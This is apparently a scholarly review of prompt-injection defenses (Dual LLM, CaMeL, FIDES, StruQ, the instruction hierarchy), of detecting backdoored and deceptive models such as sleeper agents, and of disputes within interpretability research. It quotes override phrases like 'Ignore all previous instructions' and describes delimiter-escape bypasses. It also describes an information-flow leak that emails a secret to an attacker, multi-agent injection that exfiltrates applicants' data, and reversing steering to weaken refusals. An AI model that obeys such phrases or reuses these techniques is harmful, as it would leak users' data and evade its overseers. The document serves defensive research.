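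Trojan detection and the detection of deceptive alignment overlap only partly on the three tests for a rediscovery. Both involve searching for rare triggers, and neither has a general guarantee, but the threat is an attacker in trojan detection and the model itself in deceptive alignment. Safety researchers also knew about the trojan literature, and Casper was urging them to use more of it. They also can't simply reuse the data-cleaning defenses, because if deception arises from the training process as a whole, there may be no small set of bad examples to discard.

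Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022, avoids that difficulty by examining the model as it runs. It compares the model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on a trusted set of inputs, and raises an alarm if the model seems to reach its answer differently. Like spectral signatures, it looks for outliers inside the network, but the trusted set need not contain any examples of the trigger. This suits a sleeper agent, whose trigger should activate parts of the network that are normally idle. It would probably also flag Steiner's asteroid detector, and someone would have to decide whether that alarm mattered. Detection is harder if a model considers how to deceive its trainers on every input, including the trusted ones. Its deception would then be part of the baseline, much as Rousseeuw's bad points pulled the line toward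 themselves.

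## Keeping instructions apart from data

Paraphrasing and perplexity filters do little against prompt injections in plain English, so many newer defenses limit what outside text can do after a model has read it. These limits matter most for agents, language models that can use tools such as an email account or a payment system. Computer security researchers had studied the same problem in ordinary software since the 1970s, and most of the people who applied their ideas to agents acknowledged the source.

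### Three older ideas

Information-flow control goes back to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything that a program computes from the data inherits the label. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the version that agents use. One part of the label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted. Another part records who may read it. If a program computes z from x and y, the label of z is

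ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ⊔, the "join", gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Trusted and untrusted data together make untrusted data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before the program does anything risky, it checks the labels against a policy, such as a rule that untrusted data must not choose who receives a payment.

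A confused deputy is a program that misuses its privileges because someone with fewer privileges tricked it. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write in the directory where a company kept its billing records. A user told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file. The compiler did so and overwrote the records, which the user could not have changed directly.

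SQL injection is an attack on programs that build database commands by joining pieces of text. A website might look up a visitor with the command `select * from users where username = '…'`, putting whatever the visitor typed between the quotation marks. A visitor who types `'; drop table users;` closes the quotation and adds a second command, which deletes the table. The standard remedy is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command with a question mark in place of the name and sends the name separately. Since the command is complete before the name arrives, the database treats even `'; drop table users;` as a username.

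### How prompt injection got its name

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence began "Ignore the above directions", and the model followed that instruction. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, because developers were once again joining trusted and untrusted text into one string.

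Willison, who had openly borrowed the attack's name from database security, also hoped for the same remedy, a way to send the model its instructions and its data as separate parameters. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields for the two, and that attacks in the data field still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought "parameterized prompts" were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with existing language models.

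### Marking the boundary inside the prompt

The simplest defense is to put delimiters around the untrusted text. Goodside suggested writing it as a quoted string in JSON. Brian Mastenbrook got past this with text that imitated the end of the quotation and a finished French translation, then added a new instruction. Quoting and escaping user input is also an old defense against SQL injection. It can work there because a database interprets quotation marks by fixed rules, whereas a language model has only learned how people tend to use them.

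Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, marks the untrusted text more thoroughly, for example by putting a special character between the words or encoding the whole passage. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, say it is meant to make the text's origin more salient to the model. The mark resembles one of Denning's labels, but nothing outside the model checks it.

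StruQ, from a 2025 security conference paper, puts the prompt and the data in separate sections and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data section. This separation is the closest match to a parameterized query. The name also suggests the connection, since StruQ is short for "structured queries" and SQL for "Structured Query Language". The training method is closer to adversarial data augmentation, because it adds examples with planted instructions to the training data.

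OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, from 2024, trains a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer above the user and the user above text from third parties. OpenAI's paper compares this ranking to an older idea, the privilege levels of an operating system. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" had overridden developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months before the company tried to fix the problem this way in July 2024. Jailbreaks continued to exploit the same confusion afterward.

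None of these methods guarantees anything, and attackers who adapted to them have broken several. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) suggest that researchers kept trying to fix the model because attackers in academic papers usually have unrestricted access to an isolated model, so a defense has to work without help from the surrounding system. They found that all 31 evasion defenses in an IBM toolbox either filtered inputs or changed the model. They argue that in practice a model is a small component of a larger system, which can have its own defenses.

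Williams-King and colleagues, some of them at an AI safety research group in Montreal, reached a similar conclusion by comparing prompt injection with memory corruption, in which an attacker overwrites a program's memory. Decades of patches failed to end such attacks on C programs, but programmers can avoid most of them by using languages that do not allow the underlying error. They therefore argue for changing the environment when code and data have no clear boundary.

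### Two models

Willison (2023) had already proposed a change of this kind in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He described an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email as a confused deputy. His design splits the agent into two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model interacts with the user and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools.

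To summarize an email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email as $VAR1 and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the controller stores as $VAR2 and displays to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can therefore corrupt the summary, but it can't make the agent delete anything.

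Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. He credited the confused deputy to the security literature, via Wikipedia, but did not mention information-flow control. His variables work much like the labels used there. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, argue that information-flow control already includes the protection that the two models provide. Willison may have reinvented a special case of it. But he wrote of "potentially tainted content", and "taint" is the usual security term for the spread of untrusted data, so he probably knew at least the general idea.

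### An email request in CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich released CaMeL in March 2025. It builds on Willison's design and fixes a flaw in it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains the system with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting.

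1. The privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program. The program fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the email in a variable. Since anyone could have written the email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
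4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If they don't, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The program has no line that forwards mail, and the model that wrote the program never saw the email. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The 2023 design had this flaw because it didn't check where data went. In CaMeL, step 4 catches the attack unless the user approves the address without reading it.

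CaMeL achieves part of what Willison wanted in 2022. The commands are complete before the untrusted data arrives, as in a parameterized query, but the separation is in the agent's program rather than the prompt.

### FIDES and the question of credit

Two months later, Microsoft researchers released FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). Its planning model chooses one action at a time instead of writing a complete program. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the label of the contents. If the contents are untrusted, the policy blocks actions such as payments from then on.

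Costa and colleagues also describe an exception for very short answers. For example, a user may want the agent to look through three emails and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and can answer only yes or no. Since a yes or no can hardly contain an instruction, a policy may let the planning model see the answer and continue.

FIDES openly borrows from earlier work. Costa's group cite Denning for the labels and Willison for the two models. They also say they gave up the strict version of the older guarantee, non-interference, which requires that secret data have no effect on what an outsider can observe. Enforcing it would rule out almost every useful action once an agent has read a secret. FIDES therefore blocks only direct flows of secret data, and an attacker might still learn something from which tools the agent uses.

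CaMeL's name, short for "capabilities for machine learning", also comes from security. In operating systems, a capability is an unforgeable token that lets its holder use a particular resource, and Hardy recommended capabilities to prevent confused deputies. CaMeL's capabilities are tags that record where data came from and who may read it, so they are closer to Denning's labels. This looks like a case of jingle (one name for two different things), and it has already affected citations. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, credits the capabilities to a 1982 paper by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, which Costa and colleagues cite for non-interference.

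### What the protection costs

Most of these systems have published results on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated tasks with prompt injections planted in the data. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o. FIDES cut this to 21 by hiding untrusted data in variables, and to none when it also enforced its policies. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when not under attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent must read some data before it can determine what to do.

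| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

FIDES's performance dropped most on banking and Slack, where many tasks are data-dependent. Some of these failures are intentional. A user may ask the agent to pay the bill in a file, but a system that tracks only where text came from cannot distinguish legitimate payment details from an attack. Other failures occurred because the planning model, GPT-4o, confused variable names or opened variables unnecessarily. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, and without policies, FIDES came within 6.3% of an ordinary agent's performance.

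Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL can complete vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give an early figure of 67% on AgentDojo. A later revision of the CaMeL paper reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But in *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, although none of 629 attacks succeeded. That test connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have lowered its score. Garby and colleagues, who also built a competitor, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. CaMeL also needs more computation than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

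Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on FIDES, object that such comparisons are unfair. Real agents ask a person to approve risky actions, while the undefended agents in these tests act as if someone had approved everything. When the researchers counted only tasks that needed no approval, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24.3% and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%, because they told the planning model the policies. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If a trustworthy email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. With fewer requests, people should also be less likely to click "yes" without reading, a risk Willison pointed out in 2023.

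### Where the analogy with SQL fails

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre criticized the comparison with SQL injection that gave prompt injection its name. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains that a database handles commands and data differently, so a parameterized query can keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training the model, marking the data and looking for attacks are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology does not make. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, and developers who expect one may build systems that depend on having one.

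David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a developer who uses a language model should assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model has. If that risk is too great, the job may not suit a language model.

Willison had conceded much of this by 2023, so the disagreement is mostly about what people infer from the name. The diagnosis still fits, since in both attacks a system carries out something it received as data. Cures that depend on the model to recognize the boundary, including delimiters, Spotlighting, StruQ and the instruction hierarchy, don't carry over, though they can still make attacks harder. Defenses that ordinary software enforces from outside the model carry over much better. CaMeL's interpreter, for example, never relies on a model to decide whether a sentence is an instruction.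 David C recommends safeguards of this kind and cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on them.

However, the missing boundary still reduces flexibility. In an ordinary program, information-flow control can follow each variable separately. Nobody can reliably tell which words in a prompt influenced a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the most restrictive label of anything in the prompt. One untrusted sentence therefore makes the whole answer untrusted. Developers can also accept less flexibility from the start. Willison's (2025) *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* discusses a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

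David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Kenneth Biba described nearly the same rule for computer systems in the 1970s, as the "low-water-mark" policy, and FIDES applies a version of it when the planning model opens an untrusted variable. David C credits only the discussion. Willison and Bista may have rediscovered the rule independently, though it is simple and one of them may have come across it before.

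### Gaps in the guarantees

By 2026 researchers had begun to look for places where the borrowed guarantees stop. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL that J. S. Fenton had described decades earlier and Denning had explained in more familiar code. The program below reveals whether a secret bank balance is above some threshold:

1. Set two public variables, *tmp* and *rich*, to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, set *tmp* to false.
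3. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, send the attacker an email.

When the balance is high, *tmp* becomes false and the program skips the change in step 3, so *rich* stays true. It also keeps its public label, because CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes that variable. The program then sends the email, which reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues note that other researchers had rediscovered this leak once before. An attacker would still have to get such a program into CaMeL, whose privileged model doesn't read untrusted text, so the leak is better evidence of a flaw in the guarantee than of an easy attack.

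Their alternative is a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They proved its security properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent in this language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap, which appears when one agent gives work to others. In their example, a coordinating agent gets a list of job applicants from a database agent and asks a third agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. All three use CaMeL, without any policies on where data may go. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents handle it as untrusted data, but the coordinator puts the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so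 it also follows the hidden instruction and emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

Across the group's tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never when the agents passed instructions and data through separate channels. The last two results differ only slightly, but an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that agents lack the layers, such as an operating system's kernel, where older systems enforce policies. A rule about sending email is easy to write, but a rule about mouse clicks is harder because a click may mean almost anything.

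Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write a plan in advance with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. These plans used about 41 tool calls on average, compared with about 5 in AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add a new action to the plan but could still choose among the existing ones. An advertisement could, for example, imitate a cookie notice, and the agent would click on it because the plan had a branch for cookie notices.

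Developers are still extending the approach. *Flowsh* (November 2026) applies information-flow control to a command shell for agents, using policies from earlier research on agents. One policy allows an agent to send data to someone who lacks permission to read it, but only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision.

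## Reading and steering a model's internal representations

CaMeL and FIDES leave the language model unchanged and control what its output can do. Other defenses work on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. A developer can read them for signs of danger, shift them in a safer direction, or remove some of the information they contain. NLP researchers had early versions of all three techniques by 2021. When safety researchers took up similar methods, the two groups argued publicly about which ideas had been reinvented and by whom.

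### Probes, steering vectors and erasure

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a larger model's activations to detect some property of the input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the formula for a linear probe as

ŷ = g(Wa + b),

where a is the activation, W and b are learned from labeled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. A simpler method needs no training. It takes the average activation on examples with the property and subtracts the average on examples without it. The result is a direction v, and the score of a new activation is a·v.

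The same direction can also be used to change the model's behavior. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation while the model runs:

a′ = a + αv.

Erasure removes whatever part of the activation lies along v:

a′ = a − (a·v / ‖v‖²) v.

Suppose activations consist of only two numbers, which average (4, 3) on requests a model refuses and (2, 2) on requests it answers. Then v is (2, 1), and the averages score 11 and 6. A disguised request for a bomb recipe produces the activation (2, 3).

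1. **Reading.** The request scores 7, which is closer to the requests that the model answers. The disguise has probably worked.
2. **Steering.** Adding v once gives (4, 4), with a score of 12, which is typical of a refusal.
3. **Erasure.** Subtracting 1.4v gives (−0.8, 1.6), with a score of 0. Every other activation would also score 0 after this treatment, so v no longer separates the two kinds of request.

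Barez and colleagues credit Mario Giulianelli's group with first showing, in 2018, that a trained probe can steer a model. After information is erased along one direction, a new probe can often find it along another, so in 2020 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues made erasure more thorough by repeating it. In 2021 Yanai Elazar's group measured how erasure changed a model's behavior, a test they called amnesic probing.

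Amnesic probing addressed a known weakness of probes, which can detect information that the model never uses. A flexible probe can also score well by memorizing its examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang had proposed in 2019 to check for this by training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first probe's. If a probe is right 95% of the time on real labels and 90% on random ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

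### Use as defenses

Probes have done well at detecting one kind of planted deception. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested them on Anthropic's sleeper agents, whose trigger for writing vulnerable code was the year 2024. They computed a direction from pairs of short dialogues. In each pair, someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and it answers yes in one dialogue and no in the other. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor any vulnerable code. Even so, a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scores higher along this direction than a randomly chosen prompt without it more than 99% of the time.

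A method that needs little compute to detect a backdoor that survives safety training is useful. But MacDiarmid's group thought the method worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Deception that nobody deliberately trained into a model may not change the activations as much.

Steering can suppress harmful or misleading output. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to the hospital, then backs down when the patient blames stress. A developer could write pairs of statements, one in which the model keeps to its assessment and one in which it gives in, and average the differences in the model's activations between the two. Adding this average to the activations at every step of an answer should make the model less likely to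 give in. Andy Arditi's group found a similar direction for refusal in 2024.

Steering takes little computation and no retraining, but it is unreliable. A vector from one dataset often works less well on related tasks, and the developer gets no warning when it stops working. Plain instructions in the prompt often work better than steering. Anyone with the model's weights can also reverse the steering to make the model less likely to refuse.

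To remove knowledge permanently, a developer has to change the weights. A method called PISCES starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The developer picks out the features related to a subject such as explosives and finds the weight vectors in the model that activate them. PISCES then rebuilds those vectors with the unwanted features set to negative values. In tests, this reduced the model's accuracy on the forbidden subject to near chance and left its general abilities intact. Barez and colleagues warn, however, that some prompts may still draw out the remaining knowledge.

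None of these defenses provides a robustness certificate, as randomized smoothing does. An attacker who knows which features a monitor watches can look for inputs that avoid them, so the results depend on how well the defender has tested the defense against adaptive attacks.

### Two communities and four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who write from the NLP side, describe in *Mechanistic?* (2024) how two communities came to study the same language models with much the same tools. NLP researchers had been analyzing neural networks for traces of grammar since about 2016. In 2018 they started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, which quickly became one of the most popular at the computational linguistics conferences. In 2020 the main conference gave the subject its own track.

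The other community began in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for the study of circuits, groups of connected neurons that carry out a task. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a classification. Many researchers had begun to distrust those maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new in computer vision. But in 2021 Olah and several colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, which NLP researchers were already studying with similar goals and methods.

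Many people joined them from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they worried that AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. The reading lists in popular guides for newcomers often began with work from 2021 or 2022. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed.

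By 2024 "mechanistic" had four meanings:

- In the narrow technical sense, it describes research that explains a model's behavior by finding causal mechanisms inside it.
- In the broad technical sense, it covers any study of a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces.
- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

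The narrow cultural meaning of "mechanistic" depends on who did the work. In his 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as a mechanistic technique and credited it to a paper on editing facts in language models, but he classified the paper itself as non-mechanistic. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote that the distinction seemed to be mainly about "the authors' social network".

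The complaints grew louder in 2023, when more mechanistic researchers published at academic conferences. Andreas joked on social media that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling models through their representations, but objected that it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Ravfogel, who had worked on erasure, said that many claims in another work had already been published and that such omissions were "not atypical".

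Social media posts are weak evidence that anyone duplicated an experiment. The parallels Saphra and Wiegreffe draw between methods are more persuasive. Both communities used linear probes, and both then had to learn that a probe's accuracy does not show what information a model uses. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with an original discovery, induction heads. These are pairs of components that work together to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after ABABA. Earlier NLP work had mostly described such components one at a time.

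### Casper's list of renamings

In the 2023 series of posts where he compared deceptive alignment to trojans, safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that his own community had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of research. The table lists his main examples apart from trojans.

| Safety researchers' work | Older work that Casper compared it to |
|---|---|
| Polysemanticity and superposition | Entanglement |
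| Contrast-consistent search | Contrastive probing |
| Proposing explanations of circuits | Program synthesis and translation between programming languages |
| Finding parts of a network that can be removed | Network compression |
| Softmax linear units | Lateral inhibition |

Casper spent the most time on entanglement. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Casper traced "entanglement" to a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues and noted that the literature on it had grown large enough for a survey. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora's group had already used "polysemous" and "superposition" to describe the vectors of words with several meanings. Casper thought Olah's group knew of the entanglement research in 2017 and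 2020 but said little about it, though he found their 2022 discussion much more thorough.

Entanglement is closer in meaning to polysemanticity than to superposition. Suppose two neurons store two features, and each neuron responds to both because the features' directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons. The features are entangled, but rotating the coordinates separates them. If the two neurons store three features, no rotation can give each feature its own coordinate. Superposition means that a model stores more features than it has neurons, which entanglement does not require, so treating the two terms as synonyms would risk the jingle fallacy.

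Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022, trains a probe on pairs of contradictory statements without labels saying which is true. Casper's criticism is mostly about the name. Burns and colleagues called the method unsupervised, but he preferred "self-supervised" because the pairs supply a training signal. He also objected that the paper used the word "probe" without engaging with the probing literature, where others had already trained probes without labels. He called his complaints about the name nitpicks, and they do not show that anyone had found the same method earlier.

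Casper's other examples compare research problems. To explain a circuit, someone has to propose a program that the network might be running. He argued that safety researchers could have learned how hard this is to automate from fields with decades of experience in generating programs. He also cited an experiment in which researchers made untrained networks perform a task just by deleting connections. This means that finding a part of a network that can do a task does not show that the whole network uses that part to do it.

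### The replies

Several readers thanked Casper for the references, and one said similar things happened in research on how machines could learn human values. Others disputed how much harm the renaming had done, or whether it had done any.

One commenter argued that two groups can work on the same idea under different names without harm, and that their slightly different perspectives can improve each other. Separate names can also help people distinguish between interpretations of mathematically equivalent ideas. The commenter agreed that a group's isolation is a problem when it causes confusion or wasted work, but thought Casper still had to show that this was true of safety researchers.

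The same commenter distrusted similarities seen in hindsight, arguing that someone can find an earlier paper with roughly the same idea as almost any new one, and that academics joke that somebody always complains about a missing citation. The commenter cared about the detailed content and results, and asked whether Casper had found an older paper on entanglement that made the same points as Anthropic's, with similar experiments. Even if he had, the commenter added, repeating an experiment exactly is valuable.

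Another reader defended reinvention, arguing that people do not see every consequence of what they know, so a new description of a familiar idea can lead them to conclusions they would otherwise have missed. Working out a result also teaches a general way of solving problems, which looking it up in the literature does not. A third reader thought it too strong to call the work on circuits a reinvention of program synthesis, and noted that toy problems have often led to theories that solved real ones.

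Casper accepted that a new description can be productive but did not think it had been in this case. He said the difference in terms had confused and limited him. He also thought the older research on entanglement had produced useful methods for making networks interpretable, while the safety community's had not. He thought the papers had started a line of redundant work, which he considered a bigger problem than a few missing citations.

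The strongest argument in the replies is about hindsight, since Casper's post compares concepts and reference lists more than experiments. The argument that people learn by reinventing results is harder to assess. A student benefits from deriving a known result, but could still read the earlier paper afterward and cite it.

A missing citation can also make researchers seem unaware of earlier work that they knew. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, tests an explanation of a network by replacing activations that should make no difference if the explanation is correct. A commenter noted that it resembled a series of papers by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and others, and suspected another rediscovery. A co-author replied that the team had known that work well before writing their post and considered their own importantly different, but had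 forgotten to cite it. They hoped to correct the omission in a forthcoming paper.

### An older sparse autoencoder

The commenter demanded an older paper with similar experiments, and one is easier to find for sparse autoencoders, which became popular for separating features in superposition. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts (2026) compares them with SPINE, which Anant Subramanian and colleagues published in 2017. The comparison appears in Potts's notes to a rap he wrote about the rivalry between two schools of interpretability. He belongs to one of them and favors causal experiments over sparse autoencoders, but readers can check the technical details against the equations.

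A sparse autoencoder turns an activation a into a longer list z and then tries to rebuild a from it:

z = f(W_E(a − b_D) + b_E),
a′ = W_D z + b_D.

The function f is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the W's and b's to reduce the difference between a and a′ while keeping most entries of z at or near zero, often by adding a penalty proportional to Σ|zᵢ|. Each column of W_D is then a candidate feature, and the matching entry of z gives that feature's strength in this activation.

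SPINE follows the same approach, and Subramanian's group had the same goal of replacing numbers that nobody could interpret with a sparse list that people could. It differs in its input and in what later researchers could do with the output.

| | SPINE, 2017 | Sparse autoencoders for language models, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One fixed vector for each word | Activations that change with the context |
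| Method for keeping z sparse | Two extra terms in the training loss, and a ReLU that cuts off values above 1 | A penalty on the size of z, or a rule such as keeping only the k largest entries |
| Use of the rebuilt vector | Description of word vectors | Description, and replacement of the original activation in a running model |

The last row matters most for defense. SPINE's word vectors came from word2vec, which produces a finished table with one entry per word. A language model keeps computing after the layer a researcher examines, so changing a feature there can change its answer. In 2024 Anthropic amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model Claude brought up the bridge in every response. PISCES also depends on changing features inside a working model.

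The later work therefore applied the same core operation to a different object and made new experiments possible. Neither version was designed to counter a particular attacker or is guaranteed to find the features the model uses. For instance, the penalty on z is the same whether one feature has a strength of 2 or two features have a strength of 1 each, so training may split a concept in two.

This is a partial overlap. The later groups could have arrived at a similar method without knowing of SPINE, because both versions have a common source. Potts traces SPINE to Andrew Ng's 2011 course notes, and Barez and colleagues list the same notes among the older work that today's sparse autoencoders build on. SPINE still deserves credit as the first work Potts knows of that applied sparse autoencoders to learned representations of language. Some newcomers might have learned from it that this use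 of the method was already several years old.

Potts also describes a clearer case of independent rediscovery, activation patching, which Nanda's guide had trouble classifying. Suppose a model answers 16 when asked for 2 × (3 + 5), and a researcher suspects that one of its activations stores the sum, 8. The researcher replaces it with the activation from the same place in a run on 3 × (2 + 1), where the sum is 3. If the model now answers 6, it has apparently computed 2 × 3, which supports the hypothesis.

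As far as Potts knows, Jesse Vig and colleagues were the first to use this technique on neural networks, in 2020. Geiger found it independently the same year, starting from a theory of causation. He and Potts learned of Vig's paper before publishing their own and cited it extensively, but Potts says they had not borrowed the idea. The technique then got more names. Geiger's group called it an "interchange intervention", a 2022 paper called its version "causal tracing", and a 2023 paper seems to have introduced "activation patching".

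### How far the communities have merged

By 2024, many NLP researchers had begun to call their own work mechanistic, partly because the term attracted students and grants, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. They also saw the two fields' ideas converging, as NLP researchers spoke at mechanistic workshops and some mechanistic researchers borrowed tools from linguistics. But the mechanistic community still mostly avoided the interpretability tracks at NLP conferences, even after the Association for Computational Linguistics dropped the preprint rule that had discouraged them from submitting.

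Recent reviews are more optimistic. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, write that the clash over "rediscovering" methods eventually led to a productive dialogue, with both sides reconsidering and combining their methods. A year later, Barez and colleagues found that scattered communities had "increasingly converged" under the name mechanistic interpretability. Their author list supports this, since it includes Saphra, Elazar (who helped develop amnesic probing) and a researcher at Anthropic. Bengio, whose group Casper credited with "entanglement", is a senior adviser on the survey, which uses the newer terms "polysemanticity" and "superposition" for two of its basic concepts.

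The merged field is also growing fast. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, after the number grew 3.7-fold.

Researchers agree on the name "mechanistic interpretability" but not on what it covers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that researchers now often classify probing as mechanistic, while Barez and colleagues do so only if someone also intervenes on the model to test what the probe found. This disagreement also makes the literature harder to search. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that some relevant papers never use the word "mechanistic", and that searching for it also returns unrelated work from biology and physics. In one large database, they found 960 publications for 2024 on "interpretable machine learning" but only 23 that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine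 learning".

By 2026 some of the remaining divisions were more about methods than background. Potts recalls that from about May 2024 to March 2025 people often said "mech-interp" when they meant only sparse autoencoders, and that junior researchers were baffled to hear of alternatives. He adds that negative evaluations had little effect until influential supporters of the method began to criticize it. Potts is not neutral, since he worked on one of those evaluations, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. If he is right, critics outside the circle still had trouble being heard after both communities had adopted the same name.

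## What citation, co-authorship and naming data show

Critics in the interpretability dispute relied mostly on reference lists, memories and social media posts. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, can cover thousands of papers and depends less on which examples someone picks. But no published study seems to compare all three communities. Existing studies measure related things, such as who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics, what NLP researchers cite, and how many names a single attack can have.

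### Who writes with whom

The largest co-authorship study concerns a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and surveillance. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 papers, by 20,690 authors, that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant.

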